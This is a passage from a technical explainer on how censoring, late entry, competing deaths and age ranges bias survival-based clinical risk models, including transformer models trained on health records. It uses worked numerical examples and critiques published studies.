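Training chooses the hazards that maximize the product of all these factors. If the hazard is constant, Ruth contributes exp(−3.5 × h). With D events and Y person-years in total, the logarithm of the product is D × log(h) − h × Y. Its slope, D ÷ h − Y, is zero when h = D ÷ Y, so the maximum-likelihood estimate is events divided by person-years, which gives the 2% in the example. In a neural network, h depends on the patient's record and usually on time as well, but people who leave contribute to the product in the same way.

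**Discrete-time hazards.** Piller, Orsini and colleagues (2026), in *Reduction techniques for survival analysis*, describe methods that turn a survival problem into an ordinary classification or regression problem. One of them cuts the window into intervals and gives each patient a row for every interval that they enter under observation and without the event. The label is 1 in the interval where the event happens and 0 in the others. With half-year intervals, Ruth gets seven rows labelled 0 and no rows for the last year and a half. A standard classifier then estimates hⱼ, the probability of an event in interval j for someone who has not had one before, and the risk over J intervals is:

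risk = 1 − (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − h_J)

In the example with two five-year intervals, 95.2 of the 1,000 people have an event in the first interval. Of the 452.4 still under observation after that, 43.0 have one in the second. The risk is 9.5% in each interval, so the ten-year risk is 1 − 0.905², or 18.1%, as before. A yes/no classifier can therefore handle censoring if each question covers a period when the patient was under observation. People who leave partway through an interval need a further rule, which matters less when the intervals are short.

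**Weighting by the chance of remaining under observation.** This method still uses one classifier for one window. Let G(t) be the probability that a person is still under observation at time t. Someone who has an event at time t gets a weight of 1 ÷ G(t). Someone who reaches the end of the window without an event gets 1 ÷ G at the end of the window, and someone who leaves earlier without an event gets zero. In the example, G is 1 for the first five years and 0.5 afterwards. The 95.2 early events each count once and the 43.0 later ones count twice, which makes 181 events. The 409 people who finish the window without an event also count twice, which makes 819. The weighted total matches the original 1,000 people, and the risk is 18.1%.

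The weights become unstable if few people stay to the end. If only 2% do, each of them represents 50 people, and a few chance events can change the result. G may also need to vary with the patient's characteristics, for instance if young people leave more often, and researchers usually estimate it with a separate model. *Model selection for survival individualized treatment rules using the jackknife estimator* states that weighting does not correct a risk model that has the wrong form. A weighted classifier gives the risk at only one time point, unlike the other two methods.

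### When leaving is related to risk

All three methods assume that, among people with the same record, those who leave early go on to have events at the same rate as those who stay. It does not matter if older people leave more often, as long as the model has everyone's age as an input and uses it correctly.

This assumption may fail when sicker patients move to a specialist hospital or a care home. Suppose the 500 people who left at year five had a hazard of 4% a year from then on, and nothing in their records distinguished them from those who stayed. Their ten-year risk would be 25.9%, and the average for all 1,000 people would be 22.0%. The database would contain the same data as before, so every method would still give 18.1%.

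Missing follow-up on healthy patients can bias the estimate in the opposite direction, especially in hospital databases, where researchers often have no date of leaving and treat the last visit as the end of follow-up. This rarely cuts short the follow-up of people who have an event, because they usually go to hospital for it. Suppose all 1,000 people stay in the area for ten years and 181 have an event that the hospital records. Of the other 819, half feel well and make their last visit at year five. Ending their follow-up there removes about 2,050 healthy person-years from the denominator. The estimated hazard rises to 2.6% a year and the estimated ten-year risk to 22.8%, although the true risk is 18.1%.

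Researchers cannot rule out either problem by testing the data, because both depend on what happened after the records stop. Without the assumption, the original example shows only that the average ten-year risk is between 13.8%, if none of the 452 people who left had an event later, and 59.1%, if all of them did. Researchers can narrow this range by linking to other hospitals' records or finding out why people left. They can also recalculate the risk assuming a higher or lower hazard for the people who left, and report how much it changes.

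### Nineteen models for the same patients

The classic demonstration with real patients is *Consistency of variety of machine learning and statistical models* (Li, Sperrin and colleagues, BMJ, 2020). The study used the records of 3.66 million people aged 25 to 84 from 391 general practices in England, linked to hospital and death records. The researchers picked an index date at random from each person's follow-up and included only people with no cardiovascular disease or statin prescription at that date. Follow-up ended when a person developed cardiovascular disease, died or left the practice, or at the last data collection.

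One study compared 19 models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, all but one of which used the same risk factors as QRISK3. Six were survival models, including QRISK3 itself. The others were a logistic model and 12 families of machine-learning models, such as random forests and neural networks. These all treated the outcome as yes or no and counted people who left early as event-free.

All the models ranked patients about equally well, with a concordance of around 0.87. But the models that ignored censoring predicted substantially lower risks than the team observed after allowing for censoring, which a developer would not have noticed from concordance alone. For people with a QRISK3 score of about 10%, one of the neural networks predicted risks between 2.4% and 7.2%, and one of the logistic models predicted risks between 2.2% and 5.8%.

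Li and colleagues also counted how many people would cross a treatment threshold of 7.5%. Of the 223,815 people whom QRISK3 put above it, 57.8% (about 129,000) would fall below it with another model. Of the 691,664 at or below it, 13.6% (about 94,000) would move above it. These figures are sometimes hard to interpret because they mix the effect of censoring with every other difference between the models. Counting people whose follow-up ends early as event-free lowers predicted risks, so it can hardly explain the moves above the threshold. The calibration results are the better evidence about censoring.

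The team also built a second cohort by removing everyone who left within ten years without developing cardiovascular disease, as an earlier machine-learning study had done. This left 450,000 people, about one in eight. They were older on average, because younger patients were more likely to leave their practice. In 2020, Li and colleagues knew of no software that could run machine-learning methods with proper handling of censoring on datasets of this size. SurvivEHR, the survival transformer trained on 23 million patients, shows that this is now possible.

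### What recent transformer studies do

#### Requiring ten years of records

*Estimating 10-Year Cardiovascular Disease Risk in Primary Prevention* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) combines both approaches in one model, MT-BERT. It takes in measurements such as blood pressure, together with sentences that the researchers generated from coded data, such as "The patient is a middle-aged adult". One output is a yes/no prediction. The other is a score s, trained with the Cox loss. For each person i who has an event, this loss is:

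−log[exp(sᵢ) ÷ (the sum of exp(s) over everyone still under observation and event-free just before that moment)]

The loss function can handle censoring because it keeps patients in the comparison until their follow-up ends. There was little censoring in this study, because the team included only patients with at least one ten-year follow-up period.

The direction of the resulting bias depends on how the team applied that rule. If the team applied it to everyone, a man who died of his first heart attack in year three would be excluded, and the model would underestimate risk. If the team kept people whose records ended soon after an event, the model would overestimate risk, as in the 25.2% example. Either way, the model's patients are people who stay with their practice, and the study by Li and colleagues suggests that they are older than average.

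MT-BERT had an AUROC of 0.744 in men and 0.782 in women, but it overestimated risk at the top of the range. Among men with a predicted risk of 40% or more, about 26% had an event within ten years. The yes/no part of the loss gives extra weight to the rarer outcome, which also tends to push predictions up, so the selection of patients may not be the main cause.

#### Dropping event-free patients with short follow-up

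Zheng and Tseng (2026), in *Graph-Enhanced Disease Trajectory Discovery and Temporal Endpoint Forecasting from Longitudinal Electronic Health Records*, used a transformer to predict chronic lung disease, stroke, chronic kidney disease and dementia from hospital admissions in MIMIC-IV. For their ten-year window, they excluded event-free patients with less than 3,650 days of follow-up but kept patients who had the event, however short their follow-up. They call this "censor-aware", and it does avoid treating patients who left early as healthy. But it is the worked example's second method, which gave 25.2%.

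The rule greatly raises the share of positives in the test data. Each test case is one disease at one admission, and 17,066 of the 27,122 cases (63%) are positive. The share can be this high even when the disease is much rarer. If only 5% of the 1,000 people in the example had ten years of follow-up and the rest had two, the same rule would make a true risk of 18.1% look like 53%.

The event-free patients are also an unusual group. Follow-up ends at the last recorded discharge or an earlier death, so a patient counts as free of dementia for ten years only if the same hospital system recorded a discharge at least ten years later. This excludes people who stayed well and never returned. When Zheng and Tseng tried to test the model on more recent patients, they found too few event-free cases for a ten-year window and used three years instead.

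The selection affects how to interpret Zheng and Tseng's results. The best model's area under the precision-recall curve was 0.936, but this measure depends on how common the outcome is, and random scores would get about 0.63 on these data. The researchers also improved the fit of the predicted probabilities by adjusting them on a separate set of patients. That set had the same exclusions, so the adjusted probabilities fit the selected cases rather than the patients a hospital would see. Comparisons between models on the same cases are less affected. Zheng and Tseng intend the model for research, not direct clinical decisions. In a separate analysis with discrete-time hazards, which can use incomplete follow-up, their addition to the transformer brought no clear improvement. The concordance was 0.752 with it and 0.754 without it.

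#### Treating discharge as censoring

Mesinovic and Zhu (2025), in *SurvBench*, provide software that prepares four hospital databases for survival models, along with a transformer called TransformerSurv. The model divides the window into time bins and gives a probability to every combination of event type and bin, plus one for getting through the window with no event. The part of the loss that deals with censoring is:

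- for someone with event k in bin t, −log(the probability of event k in bin t)
- for someone censored in bin t, −log(1 − the probability of any event up to t)

The loss is the survival likelihood for several kinds of event, written with probabilities instead of hazards. It is sound if the people who leave have the same prospects as similar people who stay. In the intensive care task, however, SurvBench counts patients who leave the unit alive as censored at discharge, and doctors discharge patients because they are getting better.

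Mesinovic and Zhu's survival curves show how large the problem is. In the MIMIC-IV group, 5.7% of patients died in intensive care within ten days, but the Kaplan-Meier curve ends at about 0.82, which implies that about 18% died. This standard estimate is too high because it treats discharged patients as if they still faced the same risk as those in the unit. A model trained on these labels could overestimate deaths in the same way, although it can avoid some of the error if the record shows who is about to be discharged.

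The software's emergency department task predicts three kinds of admission and counts people sent home as censored. The estimated 24-hour probabilities of the three add up to about 99%, but only 40.6% of visits in the training data ended in any of them. Mesinovic and Zhu say that these estimates apply only to people who remain at risk of admission and are not absolute probabilities. For a patient who has just arrived, going home is better treated as a competing event, like death before a diagnosis of dementia.

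They also found that a developer can handle censoring correctly and still make the probabilities less accurate through another setting. Their early versions gave deaths extra weight in the loss because deaths were rare. They measured prediction error with the integrated Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted probabilities and outcomes over time. Without the weights, the error of another neural network, DySurv, fell from 0.34 to 0.10 on one intensive care database, and its concordance changed by less than half a percentage point. TransformerSurv's error also fell, but it lost some concordance.

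### Does pretraining on time help?

Censoring also affects pretraining. If Ruth's record contains no entries between her index date and the day she leaves, a model trained to predict the next token learns nothing from those three and a half years, because there is no token to predict. A model trained to predict the time until each kind of event can still learn from them, because Ruth went that long without a heart attack, a stroke or any other event in the vocabulary.

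Jing and colleagues compared the two approaches with the same transformer and the same way of encoding records. One version predicted the next code. A second predicted the time until the first future occurrence of every code, with a term in the loss for codes that had not appeared by the end of the record. The third, ORA, predicted times and test values together. The team used MIMIC-IV and the records of 6.7 million patients at Columbia University Irving Medical Center. These are average concordances for predicting the time to heart attack, stroke and fatty liver disease after a hospital stay, plus coeliac disease at Columbia:

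| Pretraining objective | MIMIC-IV | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Next code | 0.735 | 0.674 |
| Time to each code | 0.817 | 0.732 |
| Time and value together (ORA) | 0.815 | 0.755 |

Most of the gain comes from predicting time. Adding values made no difference on MIMIC-IV and helped somewhat at Columbia. ORA had a smaller advantage over next-code training on yes/no tasks, such as death in hospital or readmission within 30 days. Its average AUROC on these tasks was 0.800 against 0.776 on MIMIC-IV, and 0.834 against 0.792 at Columbia.

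The comparison does not isolate the effect of censoring, because the time-based versions also learn about every code in the vocabulary at each step, while the next-code version learns about one. CC-Llama, an existing next-token model that encodes records differently, reached average concordances of 0.780 and 0.723, so part of the gap in the table reflects a weak next-code baseline. The test on MIMIC-IV is imprecise for individual diseases. For heart attack, the time-only version scored 0.856 and ORA scored 0.833, each with a standard error of about 0.03.

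The model placed on top of the pretrained transformer determines how the final risk treats people who leave. For the time-to-event tests, Jing and colleagues put the same kind of survival model on every pretrained transformer, including the next-code one. A hospital could instead put a yes/no classifier on ORA, label everyone who left as healthy, and get risks that are too low. The time-based loss also makes the usual assumption that leaving is unrelated to risk, and it ends follow-up at the last entry in the record, which is a weakness if healthy patients stop visiting. Concordance and AUROC measure only ranking, so these results can't show whether pretraining on time makes the predicted percentages more accurate.

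## The ages at which records begin and end

A model can measure time from the index date or by the patient's age. Age suits a model that covers a whole life, because the hazard of most diseases depends far more on how old people are than on when they joined a study. Every patient then has an entry age and an exit age. If Ruth registered with her practice at 45 and left at 63, her record helps to estimate the risk of a heart attack at 50 or 60, but not at 40 or 70.

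The yearly risk at a given age is therefore the number of people who have the event at that age, divided by the number then under observation and still free of it. In the survival likelihood, someone who enters at age a and leaves at age c without an event contributes S(c) ÷ S(a) instead of S(c), because the study could include them only if they had reached age a without the event. Ruth's contribution depends only on the hazard between ages 45 and 63.

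Few people's records cover a whole adult life, so researchers estimate lifetime risk by combining data from different people at different ages. *External validation of the QLifetime cardiovascular risk prediction tool* tested a lifetime score on about 2.5 million people, whose median follow-up was 5.7 years for women and 5.2 years for men. Such a score estimates a 40-year-old's risk at age 75 using data from people who are already in their seventies. The estimate will be wrong if treatment or smoking habits change over the next 35 years, and a test with five or ten years of follow-up can't detect that.

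### Risk in the next ten years and risk by age 80

Researchers can calculate the risk between two ages with the discrete-time method, using one interval for each year of age. Suppose the yearly probability of developing a disease is 1% at every age and nobody dies of anything else first. The risk by age 80 is 33% for a 40-year-old, 9.6% for a 70-year-old and 1% for a 79-year-old. These risks differ only because older people have fewer years left before 80.

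Urbut, Yeung and colleagues (2024) used a calculation of this kind for coronary artery disease in *MSGene*, with yearly probabilities from UK Biobank. These are their estimates for a man with high genetic risk and none of the other conditions in the model. The last column comes from the older 30-year Framingham score, which they recalibrated to the same population.

| Age now | Next 10 years | By age 80 | Next 30 years (Framingham) |
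|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2.8% | 22.9% | 13.4% |
| 70 | 10.2% | 10.2% | 33.0% |

Between the ages of 40 and 70, the man's ten-year risk more than triples, while his risk by age 80 falls by more than half. The two risks are equal at 70 because both windows end at 80. A 30-year window starting at 70 ends at 100, an age nobody in UK Biobank has reached.

A fixed cut-off therefore selects people of very different ages depending on the prediction window. Urbut and colleagues compared a cut-off of 10% for risk by age 80 with a cut-off of 5% for ten-year risk on an American score, the Pooled Cohort Equations. Among 40-year-olds who later developed the disease, 59.3% were above only the age-80 cut-off and 1.3% were above only the ten-year cut-off. Among 68-year-olds who later developed it, less than 1% were above only the age-80 cut-off and 81% were above only the ten-year cut-off.

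The choice of window also complicates comparisons between models. Urbut and colleagues report a typical error of 1.1 percentage points for MSGene and 10.9 for the Framingham score. When they kept only predictions made at ages 40 and 50, which had the 30 years of follow-up needed to check a 30-year prediction, the Framingham error fell by about half, to 5.7 points.

### Why disease risk seemed to fall after 65

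A mistake about the ages at which people's records end can reverse the apparent effect of ageing. The clearest example comes from ALADYNOULLI, a model of 348 diseases. Mass General Brigham's *A New Model Reveals Hidden Disease Signatures and Predicts Health Outcomes* describes the version that *Nature* published in 2026, which used data on more than 683,000 people in three biobanks. ALADYNOULLI is a Bayesian model, meaning that it combines prior assumptions with the data. It is not a transformer, but the same error could occur in one.

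The model sorts diseases into 21 "signatures", which are groups of diseases that tend to occur together. *Aladynoulli Documentation* gives the probability that a person develops a disease at a given age as:

probability = κ × the sum over signatures of (the person's weight on the signature at that age) × (the probability of the disease at that age under the signature)

where κ is a scaling factor. The last term is a curve over the ages 30 to 81, which the model learns from everyone's records. To learn it, the model needs to know when each person stopped being at risk of each disease under observation. The team stores these ages in a table called E.

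A journal referee noticed that the hazards seemed to decrease in very old people and suspected that competing risks such as death were the cause. The team replied in *R3 Q4*, a notebook of code and results. The first version of E assumed that everyone without a disease had been followed to age 81, but the 407,878 UK Biobank participants had exit ages between 51 and 81, with a mean of 71.7.

An invented group of 1,000 people shows how this produces a false fall:

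| Age | People under observation | Events that year | Events ÷ people under observation | Events ÷ all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 800 | 8 | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| 70 | 600 | 9 | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| 75 | 300 | 6 | 2.0% | 0.6% |
| 80 | 40 | 1 | 2.5% | 0.1% |

The true risk rises steadily, but the last column peaks at 70 and then falls sharply because most of the people in the denominator are no longer being followed, so any later illness goes unrecorded. In ALADYNOULLI, this false decline began around 65 to 70.

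The team corrected E so that each person's follow-up ended at their actual exit age. They also recalculated how common each disease was at each age, using only people the study could have observed at that age. After these changes, the curves for type 2 diabetes and heart attack kept rising with age. The model's curves closely matched the rates calculated from the records both before and after the correction, so checking that fit would not have revealed the mistake.

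Follow-up convincingly explains the fall, and the new denominators are right whatever shape the curves take. But the team supports the correction partly by noting that risk now rises with age "as expected biologically", and a rising curve can still be too low. The shortest follow-up in the notebook is eight years, although some of the 407,878 participants must have died sooner than that, so the exit ages seem to mark the end of data collection rather than death. If the corrected model still counts people as at risk after they have died, its rates at the oldest ages will be too low, and the referee's concern about death was partly right. These details come from working notebooks and may differ from the published paper.

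A transformer can make the same mistake if its training data count unobserved years as healthy. Delphi-2M's developers add "no event" tokens to each record, on average one every five years, to break up long periods without a diagnosis. They draw the dates at random from birth to age 100 but keep only those within the period covered by the person's records. Without this restriction, a man whose records end at 68 would appear to have 32 healthy years after that age.

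The observed rates that Shmatko and colleagues compare with Delphi-2M's predictions may be less reliable. For each age and sex, they divide the number of diagnoses by the number of participants minus the deaths by that age. If they applied this rule as written, the denominator at age 75 includes people who were only 60 when the data ended, which makes the observed rate too low. This would affect the comparison curves but not the model's predictions.

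### Deaths missing before recruitment

Late entry causes the opposite problem at the start of the records. UK Biobank recruited people between 2006 and 2010, most of them aged 40 to 70. Their diagnoses go back to childhood, but the cohort excludes anyone who died before recruitment, such as someone who died of a heart attack at 45 in 1995.

Suppose 500 people join a study at 50 and another 500 at 60, and everyone's hazard of death is 1% a year. Between 50 and 60, the study records about 48 deaths in 4,758 person-years, which gives the correct rate of 1%. If the researchers also count the late joiners from age 50, they add 5,000 person-years in which nobody could have died, and the estimated rate drops to 0.49%.

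Delphi-2M's training data start at birth, so they include decades before recruitment that every participant had to survive. The model therefore had almost no deaths to learn from at those ages, and Shmatko and colleagues show that many deaths are missing compared with national statistics. They note that the bias extends to diseases that often kill, such as cancer. For example, the data may include a woman who survived pancreatic cancer diagnosed at 50, but not a woman with the same diagnosis who died at 51, before she could be recruited.

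Researchers can avoid the bias by starting each person's follow-up at recruitment, but this discards all earlier outcomes. Urbut and colleagues did this in one test of MSGene to exclude the years before recruitment, which participants had to survive in order to enrol. However, the model's training data included those years. Median follow-up was about 30 years, far longer than UK Biobank has existed.

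### How a lifestyle questionnaire came to predict death

Delphi-2M's training data include no deaths from before participants joined UK Biobank, which is also when they reported their smoking and drinking and staff measured their body mass. The death rate in the data is therefore zero until the tokens for these lifestyle measures appear, and it jumps immediately afterwards. A network trained on these data will associate the lifestyle tokens, including the one for never having smoked, with a higher risk of death.

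Shmatko and colleagues moved the tokens to random dates, between 20 years before recruitment and 40 years after it, so that a token no longer indicates that someone has just been recruited. The smoking status of a woman who joined at 57 might appear at any age from 37 to 97.

The team admits that this probably also weakens the true effects of smoking, alcohol and body mass. The loss could be large. If the random shifts are spread evenly, two-thirds of the tokens come after recruitment, and nearly half come after the training data end in June 2020, where they can't help to predict anything. Shifts in the other direction show the model some answers up to 20 years before participants gave them, and a person's weight at 57 may already reflect an illness that began at 50.

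Random dates also do not restore the missing deaths. They prevent the model from linking the jump in mortality to the questionnaire, but the jump is still in the data.

Shmatko and colleagues warn that UK Biobank has little follow-up of people aged 80 and over, and that Delphi-2M does not model these ages reliably. They stopped their simulated histories at 80 and tested the model on people aged 50 to 80. The model can still output a rate for an 85-year-old, because the sine and cosine functions that encode age are defined for any age.

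### Landmark ages

Researchers can also apply the entry and exit rules when they choose index dates. In a landmark design, they pick a series of ages and ask, at each one, which of the people under observation at that age have the event in the next few years.

*Genetics, primary care records and lifestyle factors for short-term dynamic risk prediction* (Ip, Harrison and colleagues, 2025) used every age from 40 to 74 as a landmark for predicting bowel cancer in 160,507 UK Biobank participants with general-practice records. The index date for each landmark was the first day of the month in which the person reached that age. To be included at a landmark, a person had to be alive, have no previous cancer other than some skin cancers, and have at least six months of continuous records in the previous two years. The outcome was a bowel cancer diagnosis in the following two years.

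In such a study, Ruth would have one row of data at 60, another at 61 and so on, each with her record as it stood at that age. The team stacked the rows for all 35 ages and fitted one Cox model to them. Because the same person appears in many rows, they adjusted the standard errors and never put one person's rows in both the training and the test data.

This design deals with most of the problems above. Only people under observation at about 70 count towards the risk at 70. The team counted cancers only from recruitment onwards, when participants could also die. A two-year window needs little follow-up, and the diagnoses came from cancer registries, so the team could keep counting them for up to two years after a person's general-practice records ended.

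A 45-year-old can't learn much about the decades ahead from a two-year risk. A single Cox model for all ages gives each risk factor the same weight at 40 as at 74, unless researchers add interaction terms with age. Developers could instead train a transformer on the same stacked data.

Ip and colleagues' model reached a C-index of 0.73. They estimate that basic facts such as age, sex and body mass account for about a third of its improvement over chance (confidence interval 25% to 42%).

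### How much of the ranking is age

Age predicts most diseases so well that a model can get a respectable AUROC from it alone. For example, if 10 of 1,000 younger people and 100 of 1,000 older people develop a disease, a score that records only which group a person belongs to has an AUROC of 0.72 across all 2,000 people. This is because most of the people who develop the disease are older, while about half of those who don't are younger. Within each group, the score's AUROC is 0.5 because everyone gets the same score.

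The same effect appears in real models. *R1 Q10* and *R1 Q9*, two more of the ALADYNOULLI notebooks, give these AUROCs for ten-year outcomes in about 400,000 people:

| Outcome | Joined at 39–50 | Joined at 50–60 | Joined at 60–72 | All ages together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular disease | 0.651 | 0.689 | 0.707 | 0.733 |
| Stroke | 0.544 | 0.562 | 0.603 | 0.681 |
| Heart failure | 0.574 | 0.587 | 0.614 | 0.701 |
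| Chronic kidney disease | 0.539 | 0.565 | 0.600 | 0.706 |

In every row, the pooled figure is higher than the figure for any single age group. A doctor using the model to decide which of two 45-year-olds was more likely to have a stroke would do only slightly better than chance.

The gap is wider for QRISK3 because the score covers more ages. *Predictive performance of a competing risk cardiovascular prediction tool CRISK* reports a concordance of 0.863 for women of all ages, but 0.765 at ages 25 to 44, 0.708 at 45 to 64, 0.641 at 65 to 74 and 0.613 at 75 to 84. The two younger bands each span 20 years, so age still helps rank women within them, which may explain part of the decline across bands.

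AUROCs from studies with different age ranges are hard to compare. In the ALADYNOULLI team's UK Biobank data, where participants were about 40 to 70 when they joined, QRISK3 had an AUROC of 0.702. The narrower age range probably explains much of the difference from 0.863.

Delphi-2M's average of 0.76 comes from comparing people within five-year age brackets, which is a stricter test than comparing people of all ages together. Shmatko and colleagues do not mention brackets when they describe their forward test from July 2020, which gave 0.69. If that test pooled everyone from 50 to 80, some of the 0.69 comes from age alone, and the model would score lower when ranking people of the same age.

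The pooled figure is useful to a screening programme that will select people from the whole age range. But such a programme could select by age without a model, so it also needs to know how much the model adds to selection by age alone.

### Stating the ages a score covers

Developers usually state the ages at which a doctor may use a risk score. *Cardiovascular Risk Prediction in Older Adults* lists both the Pooled Cohort Equations and the Norwegian score NORRISK 2 as tools for people aged 40 to 79. A ten-year prediction for a 79-year-old extends to age 89, so a doctor also needs to know how many people in their eighties the developers observed.

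Long prediction windows need the same check. ALADYNOULLI limits its 30-year predictions to people who joined UK Biobank before age 52, because the model only covers ages up to 81. However, no participant was followed for more than 17 years after joining, so the 30-year AUROC of 0.702 for cardiovascular disease in the youngest group can reflect only events in the first 17 years.

An adequate statement for an invented heart attack score might read as follows. The score is for people aged 40 to 70 and gives the probability of a first heart attack before the 80th birthday, so this probability will fall as a patient approaches 80 even if their yearly risk is rising. The developers counted each person only from recruitment to their last date of follow-up. They observed 52,000 people at age 60, 9,000 at 75 and 1,100 at 79. The AUROC is 0.70 for people in their forties, 0.67 in their fifties and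 0.64 from 60 to 70. The software gives no result for anyone over 70.

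## Death, competing events and simulated futures

A man who dies of a heart attack at 78 can no longer develop dementia. His death is a competing event, one that prevents the event a model predicts. Censoring is different, because a patient who moves away may still develop dementia after the record ends. Ries and Seth (2025), in *TRACER*, point out that the usual Cox analysis nevertheless treats competing events as censoring. This assumes that people who died would have developed dementia at the same rate as the living, so the estimated risk is too high.

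### Ten-year risk with and without death

Suppose 1,000 people have a disease hazard of 2% a year and a hazard of death from other causes of 5% a year. If death counts as censoring, the ten-year risk is 1 − exp(−0.02 × 10), or 18.1%. The cumulative incidence is the probability of actually developing the disease within the ten years. With a constant disease hazard h and death hazard m, it is:

cumulative incidence over t = h ÷ (h + m) × [1 − exp(−(h + m) × t)]

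The part in square brackets is the probability that either event happens within t, here 50.3%. The fraction in front is the share of cases in which the disease comes first, here two in seven. Multiplying the two gives a cumulative incidence of 14.4%.

About 144 of the 1,000 people develop the disease, about 360 die without it, and the rest are alive and disease-free at year ten. The 18.1% figure also includes about 37 hypothetical cases that would have occurred among the 360 if they had lived.

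The size of the error depends on how likely the patients are to die:

| Death hazard per year | Ten-year risk with death as censoring | Cumulative incidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 18.1% | 17.7% |
| 5% | 18.1% | 14.4% |
| 20% | 18.1% | 8.1% |

For healthy people in middle age, counting death as censoring gives nearly the same estimated risk as treating it as a competing event. For very frail patients, it more than doubles the estimate. The difference also depends on the length of the prediction window. With a death hazard of 5%, the estimated one-year risk is 2.0% if death is counted as censoring and 1.9% if it is treated as a competing event.

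Hazards usually change over time, so many models divide time into intervals. TRACER, a transformer for competing events, multiplies the probability of the disease in each interval by the probability of reaching that interval with neither event, and adds the results. With yearly probabilities of 2% for the disease and 5% for death, the disease adds 2.0% in the first year and 0.93 × 2%, or 1.86%, in the second. The ten-year total is 14.7%. This is slightly above the 14.4% given by constant hazards of 2% and 5% a year, because a yearly probability of 2% corresponds to a hazard of a little over 2%.

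An 82-year-old who asks about their chance of getting dementia needs the cumulative incidence, as does a clinic estimating how many of its patients will need dementia care. A researcher who wants to know whether a drug affects the disease itself needs the hazard, because anything that kills people sooner lowers the cumulative incidence. In the table, the frailest patients have the lowest ten-year risk, although nothing protects them from the disease. The chance of staying alive and free of the disease is a third quantity, 49.7% in the example with a 5% death hazard.

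### Delphi-2M's waiting times

Delphi-2M builds competition between events into its training. After each entry in a record, it outputs a daily rate for each of 1,256 diseases and for death. Shmatko and colleagues assume that each rate stays constant until the next entry. If λⱼ is the rate of event j and Λ is the sum of all the rates, then:

- the probability that event j comes next is λⱼ ÷ Λ
- the time to the next event, whatever it is, follows an exponential distribution with rate Λ and an average of 1 ÷ Λ

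If a patient's yearly rates are 0.02 for a heart attack, 0.05 for death and 0.33 for all other diagnoses combined, the total rate is 0.40. The average wait for the next event is therefore 2.5 years, and the chance that it is a heart attack is 5%.

The training loss has one part for which event came next and another for how long it took. If event j happens after a wait of T, the loss is:

loss = −log(λⱼ ÷ Λ) − [log(Λ) − Λ × T]

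The two log(Λ) terms cancel, which leaves:

loss = Λ × T − log(λⱼ)

This is the negative logarithm of the survival likelihood. If the patient has a heart attack after 18 months, the loss is 0.40 × 1.5 − log(0.02), or 4.5. Training can reduce it by raising the rate for heart attacks or by lowering the rates of events that did not happen in those 18 months, so the model learns from the time before the event as well as from the event itself.

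Most of these competing events don't prevent one another, and only death rules out a later heart attack. If the patient develops arthritis first, a heart attack is still possible, and Delphi-2M calculates new rates from the longer record. The 5% is therefore the chance that a heart attack comes next, not the chance that the patient ever has one.

Delphi-2M's formula for one-year risk leaves out death, which makes little difference for most people. But for a patient with a death hazard of 50% a year and a disease hazard of 2% a year, the formula gives a one-year risk of 2.0%, while the cumulative incidence is 1.6%. The data include patients with death hazards this high. In one participant's record, a diagnosis of pancreatic cancer raised the predicted death rate almost ten thousandfold.

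### What the "no event" tokens do

A constant rate describes a long healthy period poorly. If a disease hazard doubles every eight years, a model that keeps the starting rate underestimates the total hazard by 20% over five years and by 63% over 20 years.

The "no event" tokens, which occur about once every five years, shorten such gaps by giving the model an updated age from which to calculate its rates. A user can also insert one to get a prediction for a date on which nothing happened.

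In his post for VVSOR, van de Wiel calls these events "fake". He argues that they greatly improve the model's performance for healthy people and make its predictions harder to interpret.

Performance depended partly on the tokens. When Shmatko and colleagues added them to a standard GPT model without the waiting-time part, it classified events almost as well as Delphi-2M. But the average AUROC of 0.76 measures how well the model ranks people for real diagnoses, so predicting an invented event does not directly raise it. The tokens also need not distort the rates, because their dates are random and each one only splits a wait into two shorter waits with the same total length.

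The objection about interpretation is stronger. To measure how much a past diagnosis contributes to a prediction, Shmatko and colleagues replace it with a "no event" token and see how the rates change. This compares a patient who had the disease with one who has an explicit marker of good health on the same date, so the measured effect depends partly on what the model has learned about the marker.

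### The years after the last diagnosis

If a woman's last diagnosis was at 61 and her follow-up ended at 68, those seven years are evidence that her rates were low. The loss should include them as Λ × 7, with no log term because no event followed.

Shmatko and colleagues describe no such term. Their loss covers the wait before each token, so the seven years can count only through "no event" tokens, and the paper is inconsistent about these. According to the main text, padding tokens do not enter the likelihood, but the Methods section includes "no event" tokens in the loss. The team also keeps only those tokens that fall within each person's "data range", but does not say whether this ends at the last diagnosis or at the end of follow-up.

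These details could have a large effect on the rates. Suppose researchers follow 1,000 people for ten years, and each person has a single possible event with a hazard of 2% a year. About 181 people have the event, in 9,063 person-years. If the loss includes only waits that end in the event, only 876 of those person-years count, and the estimated hazard is 21% a year. If "no event" tokens count and continue to the end of follow-up, the loss omits only the time after each person's last token. The estimate is then a little over 3%, still above the true 2%.

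The error in Delphi-2M would be smaller than the 21% figure suggests, because most people have several diagnoses and the time after the last one is a small part of their record. It would matter most at the ages when follow-up typically ends. The death rate is especially prone to this error because the record of someone who dies ends with a death token, so no time is lost, while survivors' records lose the final years without a new diagnosis.

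The team reports that predicted rates closely match observed cases in five-year age brackets. However, this check used only predictions made within a year of the previous token, so it provides little evidence about long periods without new tokens.

*Flexible Intensities Matter* (2026), which compares models of event sequences, makes the same simplification for UK Biobank by ending observation at each person's last event. Its software can count event-free time up to any chosen date, and the paper uses this for intensive care, where observation ends at discharge. According to the paper, earlier software libraries for neural models of this type always assume that observation ends at the last event.

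The problem may be greater in hospital records. In *DT-Transformer*, Zhu, Weckstein and colleagues (2026) trained a model like Delphi-2M on the records of 1.7 million patients at Mass General Brigham, a large American health system. They used "no event" tokens as input but left them out of the loss. They acknowledge that this way of representing time may not suit hospital records, where entries are closer together and censoring is more common.

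They then tested the model on 1.5 million patients who were alive at the end of 2022, using diagnoses and deaths from 2024. The median AUROC across 898 diseases was 0.713. For death it was 0.693, below the 0.716 achieved using age and sex alone. Delphi-2M's AUROC for death as the next event was 0.97, but that test included predictions made during a final illness.

Missing deaths may explain some of the poor result. Only 7,674 of the patients (0.5%) had a recorded death in 2024, which is implausibly low for a group in which a quarter were over 77. If many deaths are missing from the hospitals' records, the model was trained on data in which some dead patients appear alive and healthy.

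### Estimating risk by simulation

Over a long window, a patient's rates change with every new diagnosis, so no simple formula gives the ten-year risk. A generative model can simulate the decade instead, as Comet does. Delphi-2M chooses each next event by drawing a random waiting time for every possible event and keeping the shortest.

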